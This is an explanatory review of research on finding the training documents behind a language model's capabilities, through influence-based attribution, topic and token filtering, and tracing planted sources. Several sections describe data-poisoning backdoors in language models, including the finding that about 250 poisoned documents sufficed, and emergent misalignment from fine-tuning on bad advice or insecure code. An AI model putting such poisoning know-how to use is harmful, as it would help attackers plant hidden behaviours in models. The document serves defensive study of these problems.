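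One source of error is that most of these methods assume stochastic gradient descent, in which each update is proportional to the gradient. Developers generally train language models with AdamW, which also adjusts the size of each weight's update according to its recent gradients. Leaving out an example therefore changes later updates in ways the usual formula misses. Correcting for this raised the rank correlation between predicted and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 on GPT-2 at the highest of three learning rates, which control the size of each update. On Llama 3.2-1B, the largest model tested, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

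The other source of error is the straight-line approximation, which gets less accurate as the learning rate and the number of remaining updates increase. MAGIC avoids the mismatch but still uses this approximation. Deng and colleagues didn't test MAGIC, but Lee and colleagues think the same kind of drift explains its failure over a full run. If so, scores will be least reliable for the documents a model reads earliest, which a complete list also has to cover.

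### Removing the top of the list

A ranking could get the exact order wrong and still put the right documents near the top. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic language, such as insults and threats. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score each document's average influence on a large set of toxic completions. They removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model from scratch.

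Removing up to 10 per cent of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half of them reduced it by 33 per cent but also damaged the model. Its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 21 per cent, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell by 13 per cent.

Coalson and colleagues concluded that whole documents were the wrong unit to rank and delete. A training document can be thousands of tokens long, and even a toxic one is mostly harmless. Suppose a 1,000-word page contains a ten-word insult, and each of those ten words has an influence score of 5 while the rest score 0. The page averages 0.05, so it ranks below a harmless page where every word scores 0.06. Deleting the page with the insult also removes 990 useful words. In practice, punctuation and words like "the" helped raise irrelevant documents in the ranking.

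Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, identify another reason why important words count for too little. If a model gives a word probability $p$, the standard training loss multiplies that word's gradient by $1-p$. Once the model predicts a fact's key word with 99 per cent confidence, the factor is 0.01, and the word that taught the fact barely counts. In one of their examples, a document that taught an invented fact ranked 582nd out of 1,000 with the standard loss and first with a loss that lacks this factor.

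Coalson and colleagues instead scored individual tokens. They subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic text, which lowered the scores of common words. They then selected the high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 2 per cent of all tokens, and penalised the model for predicting them during retraining. This worked far better than removing documents. On Pythia-160M, the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts fell from 56 to 5.4 per cent, while perplexity rose by less than 4 per cent.

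Penalising tokens still uses them, as examples of what not to write, so it isn't deletion. Coalson and colleagues also tried ignoring the selected tokens, which is closer to what a deletion guarantee covers. The table gives the results for a larger model, Pythia-410M.

| Treatment during training | Prompts with a toxic completion |
|---|---|
| None | 57.5% |
| Remove documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 33.4% |
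| Ignore the selected tokens | 26% |
| Penalise the selected tokens | 9% |

Token-level influence scores beat the classifier, even though the same classifier judged the results. Still, about a quarter of prompts led to a toxic completion after the model had ignored every token on the list.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, got a similar result with emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45 per cent of its answers to a broad set of test questions were misaligned. Removing the most influential 20 per cent of the examples lowered this to about 40 per cent. Removing a random 20 per cent made almost no difference, and removing the least influential 20 per cent raised the rate to nearly 55 per cent.

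The scores are clearly informative. Paulo and colleagues retrained 12 times for each comparison, with different starting weights and data orders, and their scores held up across runs better than Lee and colleagues' rankings did. This may be because picking out a helpful fifth of a small dataset is easier than ranking thousands of blocks. The scores also partly transferred to other families of models, though they worked best on the model that had produced them.

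Yet the behaviour survived the removal, because a small fraction of the examples was enough to produce it. Training on a random 5 per cent produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset. A developer who deleted all but a random 5 per cent of this dataset could be no better off.

All of this evidence comes from small experiments. Coalson and colleagues tested document removal on a model with 160 million weights, and Lee and colleagues' largest model had 152 million. Paulo and colleagues and Kowal and colleagues used models with 7 billion weights or more, but they repeated only the fine-tuning. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, retrained from scratch, but on only 2 million tokens of literature. For each of four generated sentences, they removed the 20 to 100 passages ranked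 as most influential. The loss on those sentences rose more than after removals chosen by three other methods. This is good evidence that they had found influential passages, but they tested the effect on single sentences rather than on a capability. None of these teams repeated the pretraining of a model that could plausibly help with a serious attack.

### Kinds of data worth testing

One pattern in Lee and colleagues' experiment held across seeds, batch sizes and optimizers. Worked examples and primitive facts were heavily over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the skill was first appearing in the larger model, their share of each group was 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the data. Their presence at both extremes shows that the model was sensitive to these kinds of data, but not that it needed them.

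Lee and colleagues resumed training from the point where the model could solve 17 of the 200 test problems, leaving out one family at a time. As a control, they removed the same number of random blocks. They ran each version with three seeds.

| Data removed | Problems solved out of 200 (mean) |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 143.7 |
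| Random blocks | 148 |

Removing the worked examples eliminated even the little skill the model had started with. This result may be less impressive than it looks, because the worked examples were the only family with the same layout as the test, and these models are extremely sensitive to layout. Some of the arithmetic models solved up to 99 per cent of a set of problems in one format and at most 2 per cent of the same problems in plain English. The retrained models may therefore have lost the layout but kept some of the arithmetic. Lee and colleagues didn't include the retrained models in their tests of other formats.

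Matlin and colleagues' case for attribution relies on patterns like this. They accept that a document ranking is good only for the run that produced it, but think it can help researchers find properties of data, such as step-by-step working, to test on other corpora and in later runs. They think document removal failed in *IF-GUIDE* because the unit that was scored was not the unit that mattered. Finding that mismatch led to a more promising property, dense clusters of toxic tokens. They concede that nobody has shown that this property carries over to a new corpus, or that it beats a low-compute classifier once the compute used to discover it is included. They would give up their position if criteria found through attribution couldn't beat less compute-intensive methods given the same total compute.

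This is a reasonable defence, and the link between customer-support texts and OLMo3-7B's social reasoning is a good example of such a lead. But a lead only describes what to search for, and someone who needs a forget set would still have to find every document that fits the description. Lee and colleagues could delete every worked example because they had generated and labelled them all. A developer working with a web corpus would have to train a classifier to find such examples, and any it missed would be left out of the forget set.

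The description may also be too narrow. Influence scores measure what each document contributes when all the others are present, and Matlin and colleagues warn that individual scores don't add up to the effect of removing a group. A kind of document that adds almost nothing alongside better sources might be enough to teach the skill once those sources are removed.

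## Can attribution find sources that were planted?

The retraining ablations measured how much of a behaviour survived, but not how many responsible documents a search had missed, because nobody had a complete list to compare with. Planting documents provides that list. An experimenter invents a fact, writes every document that states it, adds those documents to the training data, and runs an attribution method on the trained model. Since the fact appears nowhere else, the experimenter knows every document in $G$, the full set in the recall formula, and can compute recall exactly.

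Recall on these tests ranges from almost zero to nearly 100 per cent. Where a search succeeded, the planted data usually shared something distinctive with the test, such as an invented name, a trigger or a piece of code.

### Facts about invented functions

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to find out which properties of a dataset make attribution fail. For its main task, they invented 50 functions, each returning one fixed value for any input number. A language model wrote documents about each function in seven genres, including a tutorial, a cheat sheet and a test suite. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on these documents and then asked it for each function's output, using wording that none of the documents used. The names and values were new tokens, so the model could learn them only from these documents.

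If $N$ documents describe a function, recall is the share of them that appear among the $N$ highest-ranked documents. A random ranking would score 0.02. As $N$ rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. This is a problem for anyone trying to delete a capability, because a dangerous skill probably appears in more than one document.

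Part of the decline may come from the experiment's design. Yu and colleagues kept the length of training roughly constant, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per function, but only 4 times when there were 50. Fewer repetitions probably leave a weaker trace of each document. Still, the models trained on 50 documents per function answered every test question correctly, so they had learned the facts from those documents.

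Yu and colleagues then added distractors, one-line documents that copied the wording of the test question and gave the same answer, but for a different function. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero for every $N$, and EK-FAC's fell too. In a second task, the model learned rules for sorting objects into two queues, such as sending luggage with a red strap to one of them. This is closer to a skill because the test questions describe combinations of properties the model hasn't seen. No gradient-based method scored above 0.32.

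Keyword search did well on both tasks. Yu and colleagues used BM25, which favours documents that share rare words with the query, and every function had a unique name. Documents that teach a natural skill rarely share such a distinctive word. A text that helps a model diagnose gear faults might mention derailleurs, or it might just describe a clicking noise on steep hills.

### Why the evidence gets diluted

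The CATT documents about functions are roughly 240 to 270 tokens long on average, and only a few of those tokens state what the function returns. Standard methods average over every token in a document, so the important tokens count for very little, as they did in Coalson and colleagues' toxic web pages. The usual training loss makes this worse, because its factor of $1-p$ shrinks the gradient of any token the model already predicts confidently.

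Yu and colleagues switched to the negative log-odds loss, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which lacks this factor. They also tried averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The table shows the effect on Grad-Dot, which compares document and query gradients without correcting for curvature. There were 50 documents per function, plus distractors.

| Loss | Tokens averaged | Recall |
|---|---|---|
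| Standard | All | 0.01 |
| Standard | Top ten | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | All | 0.35 |
| Negative log-odds | Top ten | 1.00 |

Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. Such a large improvement from such a small change means that the gradients already contained the evidence.

But a perfect score here doesn't show that the method would find a complete forget set in practice. The largest pool contained only 5,000 documents, and the scoring rule cut each ranking off at exactly the right number, which a developer wouldn't know. The best number of tokens to average also varied by task, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that real cases have no known answers to use in choosing it.

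The new loss did help on FTRACE-TREX, an older benchmark for tracing facts. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model, and measured the drop in factual accuracy. The new loss raised the largest drop for TRAK from 8 to 40 per cent. Averaging only the top tokens made little further difference.

### When the question doesn't resemble its source

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tried to prevent attribution methods from succeeding just by matching words. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, contains 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and several rewrites of each. Some rewrites keep the facts but change the wording or the surrounding story. Others, which they call anti-documents, keep the name, the topic and much of the wording but remove or alter the facts needed to answer the test questions. A search based only on text similarity should wrongly identify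 the anti-documents as sources.

The researchers trained nine open models on this text and then tried to trace the models' answers to their sources. They asked each question plainly and in four disguised forms. They compared eleven text-search methods with a ranker trained to match answers to sources using both the text and the model's internal activations.

| Form of the question | Best text search | Trained ranker |
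|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by filler | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Content words replaced by code words | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The figures are percentages of answers for which at least one valid source appeared in the top ten. This measure is called Recall@10, but it is more generous than recall as defined earlier. If three documents support an answer and the search finds one, the search counts as a success even though it missed the other two. True recall within the top ten can't be higher than these figures and may be much lower.

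The row for indirect questions is probably the most relevant to capabilities. Someone who asks why a bicycle clicks on hills may use none of the words in the manual the model learned the answer from. Even the trained ranker found a source for fewer than one in five indirect questions. That ranker was trained on thousands of FakeWiki answers with known sources, which a developer tracing a natural skill wouldn't have. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier add that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer but doesn't prove that the document caused it.

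### Tracing a planted backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants by adding poisoned examples to the training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a yellow square in the corner of a photograph. Researchers who plant their own backdoors know which examples are poisoned, so they can also compute recall exactly.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from a single misclassified input and works backwards by eliminating innocent data. The method splits the training examples into two groups according to how each example would affect the model's weights. It then approximates removing one group by fine-tuning the model to give every label equal probability on that group, while preserving its behaviour on the rest. If the model is no less confident in the wrong answer afterwards, the method discards that group as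 innocent. It then splits the remaining data and repeats the test until it can't discard any more.

Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, precision was at least 98.4 per cent and recall at least 96.8 per cent. In a test on one of the simpler attacks, influence functions scored less than 69 per cent on both measures. Shan and colleagues explain these low scores by a group effect, in which a backdoor needs a critical mass of poisoned examples but each one contributes too little to measure on its own.

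In one attack, the method missed about 3 per cent of the poisoned examples, but these contributed little to the attack's success. Removing only those examples and repeating the attack lowered its success rate by 0.08 per cent, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples lowered it by 1.02 per cent. So a list with imperfect recall can still include nearly all the data that matters.

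In the standard version of several of these attacks, however, a tenth of the training data was poisoned. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that Shan and colleagues' method and an influence-based alternative both do less well when the training data is unbalanced. Shan and colleagues' method did worse still on language models that complete computer code. In *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), Gao, Quan and colleagues hid 20 poisoned examples (140 for one type of attack) among 80,000 clean files, and the method missed between 17 and 89 per cent of them, depending on the attack.

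Gao and colleagues' own method, CodeTracer, missed at most 3 per cent of the planted files. When a user reports an unsafe completion, a language model describes what makes the code unsafe, and a search retrieves the 500 training files most similar to it. The language model then checks whether each file does the same thing. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time. The method also worked when the training data included 8 million clean files.

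In one case CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 clean files. That is only 0.05% of 80,000, but about two thirds of the files it flagged were clean. Losing 40 harmless files is worth it to remove a backdoor. The bigger limitation is that CodeTracer doesn't measure influence. It works because the poisoned files contain the same unsafe logic as the completion, so there is no reason to expect it to pick out the customer-support texts that seem to help OLMo3-7B with social reasoning.

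High recall matters because a backdoor needs very few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish. A hundred documents weren't enough, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

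If the same threshold applies to the documents a search misses, the recall a developer needs depends on how many were planted. With 250 planted documents, a recall of 60 per cent would leave 100, which is too few for the backdoor to work. With 2,500, the same recall would leave 1,000, and the developer would need 96 per cent to get down to 100. These numbers come from one simple backdoor, and a complex skill may need many more documents.

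### Hats and tennis balls

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a backdoor is just another feature of the data, and that nobody can distinguish it from a natural one without making assumptions. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to label pictures of other things as cats when they added a hat. A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, and the same pictures could have been in the dataset by chance.

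In their other example, a model trained on the ordinary ImageNet pictures will often label an image "tennis ball" if someone adds a small tennis ball to it. This works just like a backdoor, but nobody planted it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) likewise argues that most kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

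Every defence therefore has to assume something about the attack or the data. Some assume that poisoned examples stand apart in the model's internal representations, others that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean inputs. An attacker who knows the assumption can often violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different one, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when exactly $k$ training examples have it. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

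$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers for each of eight attacks, usually on a random half of the data. The assumption held for seven attacks but failed for the eighth, in which 5 per cent of the images were poisoned. Half the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. When they used random subsets of 30 per cent instead, the backdoor stood out clearly. A well-documented skill could be hard to spot for the same reason, since a random half of a web corpus would still contain plenty of text about it.

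Khaddaj and colleagues' argument is about finding a backdoor without knowing what it does. It doesn't rule out Shan and colleagues' method or CodeTracer, which both start from an observed failure. A developer worried about a hazardous capability also knows roughly what to look for. But the tennis ball example still raises a problem, because the same pictures create the unwanted behaviour and teach the model to recognise tennis balls. A natural skill may likewise come from documents that also teach harmless things, with no sharp line between the responsible documents and the rest.

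### From planted sources to natural skills

Failure on planted sources is more informative than success. A method that misses most of the 50 documents about an invented function in a pool of 2,500 is unlikely to find every source of a natural skill among a billion documents. But even finding all 50 may have relied on a distinctive name or a close resemblance that the sources of a natural skill lack.

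In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested a case in between, where the experimenters knew the sources but the sources looked nothing like the behaviour. They took two models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and collected the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then scored the insecure examples, along with 6,000 closely matched secure ones, by how well their gradients aligned with those of the harmful answers.

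A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5 per cent of the time in the Mistral model and 60.4 per cent of the time in the Qwen model, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Keyword search would have had little to match here, so this is decent evidence that gradients can link a behaviour to sources that don't resemble it. But a ranking as weak as Qwen's would be a poor basis for a forget set, because a list long enough to include nearly all the insecure examples would also include a large share of the secure ones. Neither model had trained on the secure examples, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart than documents within a single corpus.

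Reddy and colleagues also applied their method to Tulu 3, a real fine-tuning dataset of about 939,000 examples. They removed the 20 per cent whose gradients aligned best with unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were harder to manipulate into giving harmful answers, and the success rate of one automated attack fell by up to 22 per cent. The removed examples included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools, which few people would have thought to look for. Because nobody had planted them, there was no list of responsible examples to check against, so Reddy and colleagues could measure the improvement in safety but not how many of those examples they had missed.

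## What happens when a topic is filtered out before training?

A developer can also choose the forget set by subject instead of by influence score, removing every document on the topic before training. This produces the model that a deletion guarantee uses as its standard. Researchers have tested this approach at a much larger scale than removal by influence, for which Coalson and colleagues retrained models with up to 410 million weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each to see whether removing text about biological threats would leave a model ignorant of the subject.

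### A keyword list and 35 million documents

O'Brien and colleagues started with the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget corpus. A language model extracted specialised terms from 15,231 of them and checked each term for relevance. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms. It removed about 35 million of the 410 million pretraining documents (8.42 per cent) and 9.36 per cent of the documents in a shorter final stage of training on higher-quality text.

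A two-stage version sent the flagged documents to a small classifier and removed only those that scored above a low threshold. In the final stage of training, this cut the share removed to 4.96 per cent.

The researchers had to change the test too, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. They dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a cloze format, in which the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the one of the four options it rates most probable after a correction for length. Guessing gives 25 per cent in both formats.

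| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Two-stage filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology proxy, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| Biology proxy, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing on cloze questions, and their general abilities were intact. All of the removals based on influence scores had much weaker results. The knowledge seems to have been absent, not just hidden. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore it, although the same training quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added to a finished model. The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining on the removed subject as earlier safeguards had.

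### The price of recall

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. On labelled test documents, the keyword list had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of only 44 to 58 per cent.

The keyword list's precision was probably much lower on the real corpus, where relevant documents are rarer. The list flagged 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million. When the classifier was set to remove only documents it rated more likely than not to be relevant, the two-stage filter removed 0.94 per cent. If the classifier was right about all the flagged documents, the keyword list's precision was 0.94 divided by 8.42, or about 11 per cent, and nearly nine out of ten of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even the two-stage filter removed some harmless documents, including an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic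 and a news report about oil prices.

This over-filtering barely lowered benchmark scores, but the benchmarks were poorly suited to detecting the damage. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to check that the models still knew ordinary biology, and left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap with the target. A broad filter should do the most harm in those subjects, much as Li and colleagues' unlearning damaged knowledge of virology.

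How much useful knowledge is lost also depends on the topic. A web corpus has plenty of other text about basketball, but much less about a narrow field of science close to a dangerous one. Anthropic has warned that some capabilities with both good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. For such a capability, raising the filter's recall would also remove useful science.

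### Does a score at chance mean the list was complete?

O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure their filters' recall on the training corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They inferred from the drop in the benchmark score that recall was sufficiently high. That's reasonable if "sufficient" means that this model didn't learn the tested facts from the remaining documents, but the drop doesn't show how many relevant documents remained. In the puncture example, if the 100 missed documents were too few for a model to learn from, the model would score at chance even though the list had a recall of 90 per cent.

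A score at chance doesn't rule out a little surviving knowledge either. On the 1,076-question cloze test, a model that knew 29 of the answers and guessed the rest would average about 27 per cent, which a single test couldn't reliably distinguish from pure guessing.

The two question formats also give different results. With the strong filter, the model did no better than guessing on cloze questions, but on multiple choice it kept 10.4 points of the unfiltered model's 18.0-point margin over guessing (58 per cent). The remaining margin could be real knowledge that is easier to use when the options are visible, or it could come from shortcuts that the clean-up missed. O'Brien and colleagues lean towards shortcuts, but the question is unsettled. A developer who ran only the cloze test would therefore think the filter much more effective than one who ran only the multiple-choice test.

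The keyword list also came from WMDP's biology forget corpus, which includes papers that the test questions were based on. The filter was therefore especially likely to catch documents about the tested facts, and the score would be a poor measure of hazardous knowledge that neither the papers nor the questions covered. The 98 per cent recall has the same weakness, because most of the relevant documents in the labelled test set were papers from that corpus or rewrites of them.

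An experiment at Anthropic suggests that such figures can mislead. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several classifiers for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write some. The classifier that did best on these had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96. But when they used it as a second check on documents that another classifier had flagged, the combined filter slightly raised the model's score on WMDP questions. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

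Chen and colleagues' best filter lowered the model's WMDP score from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, which removed a third of its margin over guessing. They also read a sample of the flagged documents and confirmed that these were harmful, which is good evidence that the filter was precise. But two thirds of the margin remained, which suggests that the filter missed a lot of harmful text, or that the model could answer many of the questions from harmless text.

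O'Brien and colleagues' models were also fairly weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50 per cent on the public biology questions. That model scored 36.3 per cent on the cloze questions, compared with 49.8 per cent for Tulu-3 8B, an open model of similar size. A better-trained model might have learned something from the documents the filter missed.

The filtered models could still use the knowledge when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. The filter had removed stored facts but not the ability to read a technical passage and apply it. The models presumably learned that ability from millions of ordinary documents, which no list of texts about biological threats would include.

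It's also unclear how far the result extends beyond facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. A practical skill like diagnosing gear faults is somewhere between the two.

### Filtering words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to make filtering more precise by removing individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

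Their measurements of the corpus support Coalson and colleagues' view that whole documents are the wrong unit. Only about 23 per cent of the documents contained no medical tokens. In about another 40 per cent, medical tokens made up no more than a tenth of the text. A forget set of every document with any medical content would therefore include about 77 per cent of the documents. The researchers' document classifier flagged a more practical 18 per cent, but about half the tokens in those documents weren't medical, and it missed all the medical passages scattered through the rest.

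The researchers labeled tokens as medical if they strongly activated features associated with medicine inside an existing language model. They then trained a smaller, faster classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole corpus. In one version of the method, the new language model could read the medical tokens as context but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, the researchers replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

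Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown. They tested how well a model trained on filtered data predicted medical text, then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For the largest models, replacing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that an unfiltered model could match the filtered one with about a seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30. Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two medical exams down to around chance, so the exam scores again hid a difference between the models. Judging by how well each model predicted medical text, the document-filtered one had learned far more medicine than the token-filtered one.

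Timing matters too. Starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

### What mislabelled text does to the filter

Every classifier makes mistakes, and Rathi and Radford tested how much they matter. Their best classifier disagreed with the original token labels 11 per cent of the time. They made it worse by flipping a random share $r$ of its labels, which gives an error rate of

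$$e = 0.11(1-r) + 0.89r$$

Flipping one label in twenty raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 per cent. Models with up to 521 million weights were then trained on the filtered text.

The slowdown followed a power law, falling steeply as errors first increased and then levelling off. Under a power law, going from 11 to 22 per cent error reduces the slowdown by the same proportion as going from 22 to 44. If the curve continues below 11 per cent, the last few errors matter most, and an almost complete forget set could be much worse than a complete one. The experiment couldn't test this, because 11 per cent was the lowest error rate available.

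Random flips are also an imperfect model of a real classifier's mistakes. They leave behind a small sample of every kind of medical text, whereas a real classifier might catch nearly everything about surgery and miss most of what patients write on forums about their symptoms. The overall error rate could be the same, but the model could still learn quite different things from the text that remains.

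A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold so that it removes anything even slightly suspicious. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. The aggressive filters removed nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, and larger models were better at learning the permitted subjects from what remained. A poor classifier can therefore still filter well if the developer has enough compute. But the aggressive filters also made the models worse at everything, and a developer already training the largest model its compute allows has none left to make up the loss.

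Even a perfect topic classifier might miss some text that contributes to a capability. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects medical knowledge, and that some highly influential text may not contain any.

### A corpus where every item has a label

Protein databases avoid much of the classification problem. Protein language models are trained on amino acid sequences, written as strings of letters, and learn to fill in hidden letters. Each database entry records which organism the protein came from, so researchers can look up the viral proteins they want to remove instead of guessing from keywords.

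Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered the training data for models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11 per cent of the entries. Their widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, or 4.8 per cent. For models with 650 million weights, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 and the widest by 0.161, so removing about 42 times as many entries raised the loss only 1.6 times as much. The models' performance on other proteins barely changed, so over-filtering did little harm here, at least on the tasks the researchers measured.

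The effect of filtering grew with model size, as it had in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Filtered models still improved on the filtered subject as they got larger, but more slowly than unfiltered models did. In one of the protein tests, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation between predicted and measured effects on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter and by 0.071 in models trained on no proteins labelled as viral. The filtered models got about 36 per cent of the improvement from other proteins, although the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 13 to 60.

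Even if a forget set includes every item with the right label, removing it can leave part of the capability in place. The increase in loss also varied between types of virus much more than the average shows. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, one viral family accounted for about 78 per cent of the increase across the well-sampled families.

Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model, though the cost rose with model size. This is a serious weakness for a developer who publishes a model's weights, but it's a separate problem from completeness, because someone could teach the model the same material again even if the forget set were perfect. A result more relevant to completeness is that further training on measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, also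 recovered part of the lost ability to predict mutations.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so the differences between sizes are uncertain. They also point out that their tests measure performance on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

It is hard to predict from these experiments what would happen in a much larger model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that the filter misses. O'Brien, who co-led the largest of these experiments, expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but eventually fail as models improve. If he is right, a forget set that looks complete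 when tested on one model could be incomplete for its successor, even with the same corpus.

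## Does a capability rest on few documents or many?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because a small share of the documents supplies it. If they are right, how feasible it is to build a complete forget set depends on how widely a capability's sources are spread through the corpus. A dangerous skill usually requires both rare facts and common procedures, such as solving an equation. The evidence suggests that rare facts rest on relatively few documents, though on more than the ones that state them. Common procedures seem to depend slightly on each of a very broad range of documents.

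### Concentrated and diffuse dependence

Take the $N$ documents with a positive influence on some question, rank them from highest to lowest, and write $s_{(i)}$ for the score at rank $i$. The share of influence held by the top $k$ documents is

$$C(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{(i)}}$$

Dependence is concentrated if $C(k)$ gets close to 1 within a few documents, and diffuse if it climbs slowly. Here are two invented curves, each for a million documents.

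| Top-ranked documents | The year a village bicycle factory opened | Working out a gear ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 85% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 60% |

A forget set of 1,000 documents would account for nearly all the influence on the first question but almost none on the second. To remove even 60 per cent of the influence on the second, a developer would have to delete a tenth of the documents, and the model also learns other things from most of them.

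Real curves can fall between these. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced the training data behind induction heads, small components that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The most influential 10 per cent of samples accounted for up to half of the positive influence, so at least half was spread over the other 90 per cent.

A curve for one question can also mislead about a whole capability, because it doesn't show how much the influential documents overlap from one question to the next. Knowing when 500 factories opened might require 500 separate groups of documents, while the same documents might help with every gear-ratio question.

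### Retrieving a fact and following a procedure

The best-known study of this is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used EK-FAC on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and scored 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each. Each model got 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, both models had to find the slope of a line between two points. The smaller model also had to do two-step arithmetic, and the larger one had to solve linear equations.

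The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01 per cent.

| Questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

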